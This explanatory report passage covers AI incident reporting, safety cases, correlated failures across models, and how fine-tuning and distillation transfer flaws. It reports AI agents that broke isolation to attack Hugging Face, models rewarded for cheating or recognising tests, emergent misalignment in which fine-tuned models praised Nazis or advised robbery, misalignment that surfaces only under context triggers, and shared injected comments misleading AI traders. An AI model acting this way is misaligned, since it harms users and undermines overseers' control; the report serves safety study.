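Article 73 applies to systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the article may have little effect before then. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition and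 takes effect in January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version of the New York law tied reportable incidents to much larger harm, or an increased risk of it: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The EU's definition leaves out near misses, and California's includes few of them. JetBlue Flight 1230 caused only minor injuries, yet it led Airbus to correct thousands of aircraft. A comparable AI failure might not count as a serious incident under either law. California's rule on deception is a useful exception because it can require a report before anyone is harmed.

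Sidhu and colleagues find gaps at every stage, from defining an incident to analysing it. They leave open whether one model harming people in many separate deployments counts as one incident or many, which is especially important for identical copies. Suppose a flaw causes a small loss at each of 1,000 companies. Each loss may be too minor to report, although the total is large. Even if all 1,000 companies report, a regulator may not notice the connection unless each report names the underlying model and its exact version. The company that sells the product may know the model and version, but its customers often do not.

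Detection is also incomplete. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 percent of incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. These were faults in the service, which customers often notice quickly. Monitors might miss a larger share of subtle errors in what a model writes. The developer, the cloud company and the customer may also each have only part of the evidence. Unlike aviation, AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

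Even where the law requires a report, authorities need the means to act on it. EU authorities can order a high-risk system off the market, but they may not know who is running it, which is a problem with open weights generally. No body that investigates AI has powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. The closest recent equivalent to one of the Board's investigations is an inquiry by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, into the Hugging Face attack.

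Some companies have begun to disclose more voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI published rules for reporting cases where its models behave in unintended ways, along with six previously undisclosed incidents. One of them dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Other developers may have run models with the same fault during those 11 months. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no common standard for such reports. Under its rules, OpenAI's own senior safety staff decide which cases need further investigation.

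### Arguing for safety before a failure

All these measures assume that a failure can be small enough to study. When that is doubtful, developers can instead try to show in advance that a system is safe by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Under fly-fix-fly, a design stays in service until somebody finds a fault. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, because an operator may not start without a convincing one.

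On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases.

Staged release would not be enough here because a capable model can do harm before its developer releases it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in response to that attack and to early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour.

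The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed guidelines. They recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and keep attacking their own containment systems to find gaps. A monitoring system should automatically pause a run when it detects a serious problem. Developers should also store tamper-proof records of what agents did, which would give investigators something closer to a flight recorder. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of models after release.

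The proposal still relies on learning from accidents. The call for safety cases followed an accident, and much of the guidelines covers how to investigate the next one. Safety cases have followed accidents in other industries too. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Each operator then had to look for similar dangers on its own platform without waiting for a fire there.

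A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near hot pipes. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by assuming a model is safe because it has completed a billion conversations.

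OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is not sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full. It also matters who can reject a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could provide some outside scrutiny, although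 it would be examining its own founders.

The strongest safety cases will probably depend least on predicting how a model behaves. If a model in training has no route to the internet, it cannot attack another company's website, whatever flaws it has. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access for this reason, and has its strongest models try to break out. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated. OpenAI concluded from the attack that it should not rely on isolation alone, and added monitoring in most places where its leading models run.

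## How often copies and related models fail on the same inputs

A backup or a second model protects people only if it works when the first one fails. The oldest direct test of this in software used programs written by people.

### Programs written to one specification

N-version programming runs several separately written programs and takes the majority answer, on the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact with each other, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of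 a program's 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

Knight and Leveson found that programs failed on the same cases much more often than chance would predict, and they rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes their conclusion, which applies only to the problem they used. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

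Proving that models fail independently would be much harder than showing that they fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. A million tests can expose frequent joint failures, but ruling out very rare ones would take billions.

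Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-case screen. Of these, 27 never failed in a million cases. At least two of the other 21 failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, this happened on 419 cases, compared with an expected 3.

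Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in models from several companies, though no programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent system, 34 of 52 failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems.

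Majority voting still cut failures to about a third, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures more than a thousandfold. The 115 expected joint failures would be spread over 1,128 possible pairs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would fail on about 0.3 cases.

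Both experiments used a single specification, and Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to its hard or ambiguous parts. If they are right, one clearer sentence in the specification might remove a shared fault from every program, but switching to another company's model would not.

### Three measurements that look alike

Studies of language models report several kinds of agreement, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

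| Quantity | What researchers would compare | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | Different models' answers to the same question | Whether a second model is a useful backup |
| Agreement between runs | One model's repeated answers to the same question | Whether copies that meet the same input fail together |
| Failure at the same moment | The number of copies in use that fail within, say, an hour | How much harm occurs before anyone can react |

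Researchers have measured agreement between models on a large scale and agreement between runs on a much smaller one. No one seems to have published a measurement of simultaneous failure across a fleet of deployed language models. The two measures of agreement cannot replace it, because copies that always fail on a certain question will still fail on different days if their users ask it on different days.

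### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

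When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Helm questions have four options, three of them wrong, so wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

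These percentages do not measure how often two models fail together. Suppose each of two models misses 20 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 percent of all questions, but they could both be wrong on as many as 20 percent. In either case, they could give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions both miss. An operator that compares two models' answers to catch mistakes needs to know how often both are wrong and how often their wrong answers then match, because the comparison misses only the errors that match.

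When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. On Helm, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer in about 60 percent of these cases. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared basic design about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. It is therefore not clear that accuracy matters more than common origins.

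One likely reason that more accurate models share more of their errors is that they rule out the obviously wrong options, so when they still fail, they tend to choose the same plausible-looking one. Weaker models miss easy questions too, and their mistakes are more scattered. Developers also train their models on much of the same text, in similar ways.

Some of this agreement may come from flawed test questions rather than model errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. In some cases the test was flawed. Such flaws distort the results most for good models. If the answer key is wrong on 2 percent of questions and the models answer those questions correctly, the key accounts for one in twenty recorded mistakes for a model that misses 40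 percent, and one in five for a model that misses 10 percent.

Brand names can also hide how similar two models are. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, so an operator that bought both for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models.

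Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used a company's strongest model as the judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most.

Kim and colleagues used questions from school and professional subjects and models from 2025 or earlier. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested more recent models and asked whether an operator could predict which pairs are likely to fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. The saving is larger when the answers share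 patterns of wording and order. They corrected for how often each character appears, so that only the order of the characters counted.

They compared this measure with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests, in which each model answered every question five times. A score of 0 meant that a pair of models shared no more wrong answers than expected for those questions, and 1 meant that they shared as many as possible. The most similar fifth of pairs averaged 0.167, and the least similar fifth averaged 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure in this way.

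The pattern was in the same direction on all ten tests but was weak. After adjusting for accuracy and meaning, the correlation was −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1, and on six of the tests, considered individually, it could have been due to chance. Even the least similar pairs failed together more than expected. Tieman and Markou compared existing models in pairs and did not test whether a group chosen by their method would be more reliable.

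### Monoculture in hiring

Each company has a reason to buy the most accurate model, even if everyone is worse off as a result. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem in 2021 as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to the summary of the theory in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate judgements made separately.

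Suppose two employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 percent of the time, independently. Both then adopt the same algorithm, which wrongly rejects good applicants only 10 percent of the time. Each employer makes half as many mistakes as before, but the chance that both reject a good applicant rises from 4 percent to 10 percent because they now make the same mistakes.

This can happen even when the employers use different models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that each person's outcomes become more alike whenever the systems that judge them share components. Cohen and colleagues examine shared training data. Retraining a model on the same data may correct a mistake that came from chance events during training, but it does little for one that came from a gap in the data. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up 1 in 10,000 of the population and the data covers 10,000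 people chosen at random. There is a 37 percent chance that the data includes nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on it may reject them. With five times as much data, that chance falls below 1 percent.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the effect in real decisions, using records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that trained models to recommend applicants for each position based on their results in online games. The models did not recommend 42 percent of applications, and employers seldom considered those further.

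Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each application had independently had a 42 percent chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 1 in 6,000. That comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others. But when Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate, applicants were still rejected from every position more often than they would have been if rejections were independent.

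They found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not all rely on one vendor. But that experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers instead of algorithmic recommendations, so the vendor is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

Shared models explain little of the excess. Although 42 models served more than one employer, few applicants met the same model at two of them. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days, so one bad session could affect a person's applications for most of a year. The researchers ran 495 of the models on 939 applicants to check whether all of them would reject anyone. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But people who applied only to the kinds of positions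 that similar applicants chose would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

This is strong evidence of correlated decisions but weaker evidence of correlated errors, since some applicants may have been unsuitable for every job they applied for. The pymetrics models were also much simpler than language models.

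The rejections were spread out over time, which should have allowed people to learn from them, but no single employer could see the pattern. A racial disparity was also hard to find. Earlier research by pymetrics pooled all the positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that in about 11 percent of positions, Black applicants were selected at less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group.

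### Whether shared errors reach human judgement

If people copy the models they consult, an error in one model could spread through decisions that look like independent human judgements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google first answered 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models together would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

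That correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common, because Spiro calculates errors by subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast. Suppose two people independently give each of many events roughly a 70 percent chance, and 70 percent of the events happen. Neither person is biased, but both are about 30 points too low when an event happens and 70 points too high when it does not, so their errors correlate almost perfectly. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

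Spiro then examined 179 questions that were already open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Between October 2022 and February 2023 or later, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in. After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the outcomes, any remaining movement towards the models' answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

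The test could easily have missed a real effect, because a study of this size had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence from the models as large as Spiro's best estimate. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models. None of those models was available by early 2023, so the forecasters could only have consulted earlier ones. The result is some reassurance about expert forecasters in the first months of ChatGPT, but that reassurance doesn't extend to a busy clerk in 2026 who accepts whatever a model suggests.

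Spiro also found that before ChatGPT existed, people were already wrong about the same topics as the models. Human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics, which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. With only five topics, the correlation could be due to chance. If the models did learn their biases this way, people who check a model's work may overlook some of its errors even if they never copy its answers, because they would have made the same errors themselves.

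### Repeated runs of one model

Copies of one model have more in common than any two different models in these studies, so they should agree at least as often on the same input. The evidence is less complete than for different models, but most of it supports this. In the experiment by Zhang and Martinez, ten judgements from the same model were worth fewer than two independent ones, even with random sampling. The pymetrics models had no randomness, so they always gave the same score to the same game results.

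In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three achieved 43 percent of the improvement in reliability they would have had if their programs failed independently. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30 percent. Suppose a single program fails 100 of 1,000 tests. Voting among three such programs would cut that to 28 if they failed independently. With 43 percent of that improvement, about 69 failures would remain, and with programs from a single model, more than 78 would.

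The programs in such a group may also differ in language or in the instructions used to generate them, so this does not test repetition alone, but those differences should have made the programs less alike. Kim and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Wu and others with a similar result. A model's programs varied less than the human-written ones it had learned from, and neither more random sampling nor different prompts restored the variety. Programs varied even less when the model had been fine-tuned on human ratings, as most chatbots are.

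Small changes in context can sometimes make copies of a model give different answers. Ghanem cites an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4 whether pieces of code had security flaws. Renaming parts of the code changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated functions did so in about one in four. GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones may be less sensitive to such changes. If they aren't, two copies that encounter the same fault in slightly different contexts may not both fail. Copies would then fail together less often, but investigators would also find it harder to tell which other deployments are at risk.

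A more useful experiment would run a current model a thousand times on each of many realistic tasks and report the share of failures for each task. That would show whether copies usually fail together, as Qwen's did on the chemical hazard statements, or whether a second attempt often succeeds. Existing studies have not done this. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of model, agent system and language, and expect that another round would change the exact counts. Tieman and Markou asked every test question five times, but mainly to compare models.

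### Copies that react to the same news

The closest thing to a test of whether copies fail at the same moment is a simulation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues had AI models trade a single imaginary asset. The researchers set its true value, which started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. The other traders bought and sold at random. Each market contained only one kind of AI model, so for this section's purposes its AI traders were copies of each other.

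With ordinary commentary, the AI traders' agreement was useful, because the price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were AI. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. The share of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent under ordinary commentary to 68, 54 and 42 percent for the three models.

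The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they obeyed a shared instruction. Ross and colleagues ran each version of the market only three times, and real markets, unlike the simulated one, have many assets and traders who learn from their losses. Still, the experiment shows that one false source can make copies that usually correct errors add to them instead, all in the same round.

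A separate part of the study compared seven models in 64 trading situations. More capable models traded more alike, even after the researchers removed the part of each trade that responded to a wrong price. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Averaging trades across models, however many took part, could remove only about half of the variation left after that adjustment. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably make the link with capability look more certain than it is. The link is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found on exam questions.

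To predict simultaneous failures in real use, researchers would also need to know how many copies receive the same input within a short time. Suppose text on a web page makes 90 percent of the copies that read it fail. If 500 copies read the page in an hour, 450 fail, but if a tool used by a million copies inserts the same text into every conversation, 900,000 fail. The failure rate measured in a laboratory would be 90 percent in both cases. Companies that run the models could count the copies exposed from their logs, which outside researchers generally don't have.

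## Whether a lesson still holds after fine-tuning or in a new context

The number of copies that will read an input helps predict the next failure only if those copies still behave like the one investigators studied. Customers often fine-tune AI models and rewrite their instructions, so the model in use may no longer be the one that failed. Aviation regulators have long had to decide when a changed aircraft still counts as the same type.

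### How aviation controls changes to a design

A regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and the type then determines which other aircraft a lesson applies to. Under *Airworthiness Directives*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and expects the same condition in others of that type.

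A manufacturer that wants to change an approved design must show that the change and every area it affects meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* allows exceptions, such as for changes that the FAA considers insignificant. A change always counts as significant if it alters the general configuration or undermines the assumptions behind the original approval. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate if the change is so extensive that regulators would have to investigate almost everything again.

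The FAA tightened these rules in 2000 because manufacturers were designing fewer completely new products and repeatedly changing old ones (FAA, 2000). The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) adds that small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. The FAA therefore considers each change together with the relevant earlier ones. When a manufacturer gets approval for a design change that fixes an unsafe condition, the eCFR also requires it to make the details available to all operators of the type.

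Reviewing a changed design depends on someone recognising what the change affects. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a changed version of a design it had certified in 1967, and the danger in the new flight-control software was missed in the review.

Crash tests rely on the same idea of a type. A manufacturer wrecks one car, and the result applies to others of its type because they have the same frame, weight and airbags. Engineers understand collisions well enough to ignore differences in colour and mileage. Nobody has a comparable understanding of which differences between two AI models can safely be ignored.

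### What counts as the same model

Fine-tuned models far outnumber the models they came from. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436, about 90 percent, descended from 161 base models. Most had been through no more than two rounds of fine-tuning, but the longest chain had 40 rounds.

These family trees are unreliable. Model-sharing sites let people name the parent of a model they upload, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that naming a parent is optional and that the sites cannot check whether the named parent is correct.

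Safety tests on a base model don't show whether models derived from it are safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that people can turn a model that passed its tests into one that would have failed them, and that nothing ensures anyone tests the new model before use. A developer that offers fine-tuning only on its own servers can at least watch for unsafe changes and withdraw access.

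When developers update a model often, small changes add up, which is the problem that worried the FAA. If each update changes the model's behaviour in a random 2 percent of situations, about 18 percent of situations will have changed at least once after ten updates, even though each version was very similar to the one before. A developer that compares each version only with its predecessor could easily miss this, so it should also compare new versions with the last one it tested thoroughly.

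A lesson from one deployment's accident can apply to another deployment if the two are alike in whatever caused it, even if they differ in other ways. Investigators can test this by running the failing case on both. If the failure rates are similar, the lesson probably applies to both.

### Fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour

*SafeTune* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training even though the new training data, such as medical or legal text, contained nothing harmful. This weakness is in the fine-tuned version and not in the original, so the company that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to find it.

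In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20 percent on eight questions the researchers had selected for producing interesting behaviour, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

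*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that help to explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. One version of the model learned from secure answers to the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither version became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code has this effect only when the examples imply that the assistant has malicious intentions.

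Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any one of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. With training data written by people, however, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

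Other models vary much more. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, then repeated this with a second random seed, which changes the chance elements of training. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

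Studies disagree about the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship among eight open models. It also notes that some apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability, since all eight became less coherent. Dickson (2025), as summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found misalignment rates well below 1 percent.

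Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data isn't malicious. In *Position* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 percent of its coherent answers to general questions counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5 percent with scatological preferences. An earlier study had found a rate of about 4 percent after training on deliberately harmful code.

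These results make aviation's rule about changes hard to apply to AI. An aircraft manufacturer has to check the areas that a change affects, and engineers can usually trace them through the structure and wiring. But a company that fine-tunes a model to write code has no obvious reason to check the model's medical advice. It also can't rely on another company's experience, because the same training data may affect one base model but not another, or even one training run but not the next.

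Lessons about how to fine-tune may carry over better. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill.

### A repair may work only in the context where someone tested it

Wang and colleagues found that, in their tests, further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues checked whether misalignment still appeared in other contexts after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest answers. The resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When instructed to format its answers as computer code, which resembled the insecure-code training, it gave misaligned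 answers about ten times as often, at a rate of 0.41 percent.

The repair helped, but at that rate about 4,100 of every million answers in the wrong format would still be misaligned. A company that tested only ordinary questions could think it had removed the flaw completely.

Mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones from the start hid the problem even better. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for code formatting. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

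A company that corrects a model after an accident should test the correction in varied contexts, especially ones that resemble the original failure. This is harder than crash-testing a car, where engineers know the directions a collision can come from, because the company may not know which contexts could bring the failure back.

Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in text, that appeared in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined, whatever training had caused the misalignment. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. A lesson about this internal cause might therefore apply to many derived models, even if they misbehave in different ways. Customers of a closed model cannot check for the pattern because they don't have access to the model's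 internal activity.

### Changed instructions: Grok in July 2025

Grok failed again on 8 July 2025, two months after the "white genocide" episode, posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. A few days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had been active for about 16 hours. xAI said it had brought back old instructions but had not changed the underlying language model. One instruction was not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so an extremist post could lead to an extremist reply.

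All the copies of Grok answering on X received the same changed instructions, so every user there was exposed to them. If investigators had tried to reproduce the failures with the same weights but the usual instructions, they might have found nothing wrong. If xAI's account is correct, the company could fix the service without retraining the model.

Whether other companies should avoid those instructions depends on their models' weights, because the same instruction can affect models differently. Dubiński and colleagues tested an instruction with very similar wording on several versions of GPT-4.1. It produced especially high rates of misalignment in versions that had been instructed to act as a malicious assistant while being fine-tuned on insecure code, a technique meant to stop bad behaviour from spreading to other contexts. It did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions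 fine-tuned on secure code. This does not explain what happened to Grok, but it shows that a record of a safety lesson about instructions also needs to include which model received them.

### Flaws that survive fine-tuning

Some evidence suggests that derived models keep their parent's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that inputs designed to defeat a base model worked better on its descendants than inputs designed to defeat unrelated models did. The paper adds that weaknesses pass from parent to child but not the other way, because fine-tuning begins with the parent's weights.

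This suggests that rerunning the case on the base model is a useful first step after a derived model fails. If the base model fails too, every model derived from it may need checking. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the fine-tuning or the context, and other derived models may be safe.

Users may not act on a flaw found in a published model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged. It found references to these models in over 21,000 places in published code, and 419 models fine-tuned from them. One flagged model had 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned descendants, some of which had inherited its unsafe file format. Most of the flaws were conventional software problems, such as files that can run hidden programs when opened, so the study is better evidence of how warnings reach users than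 of inherited behaviour. The true number of descendants may be higher, because the count relies on people naming the parent model.

Models can also come to share weaknesses without sharing a parent model. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated how many different attacks someone would need to defeat every model in a group. A lower number means the models share more weaknesses. For eight models from five developers, the average fell from 5.4 attacks to 4.1 after the models learned from the outputs of one teacher, DeepSeek-R1. For another group of six, the average barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.1, but it fell to 1.7 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6.

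Part of the drop may have come from each model becoming weaker on its own. But in a third group of ten small models, individual resistance fell by about 5 percent, while the number of attacks needed to defeat 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent. A company that buys models from two developers for variety should therefore ask what each model learned from, as well as which base model it uses.

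### Subliminal learning

Distillation can pass on traits that are not visible in the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model trained on number sequences written by a teacher model came to prefer the same animal as the teacher. They had removed everything except the numbers from the teacher's output. They called this effect subliminal learning and found it only when both models had the same base model.

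Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined how closely the teacher and student models have to be related in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many students on numbers from teachers with animal preferences, and control students on numbers from teachers without them. The table gives the share of students that became more likely to name the animal than any control student was, and the typical increase among those students. The models are small, and most have about 160 million weights.

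| Relationship between teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect still appeared without a shared base, though it was much weaker. The 19 percent in the third row is well above the roughly 2 percent that would be a high result by chance. Two other studies found no transfer between different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between OLMo and Qwen, two families of open models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, using a teacher that had learned to count letters in words and then answered unrelated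 everyday requests. A student with the same base, trained on those answers, improved at counting letters by about 17 percentage points, while one with a different base did not improve.

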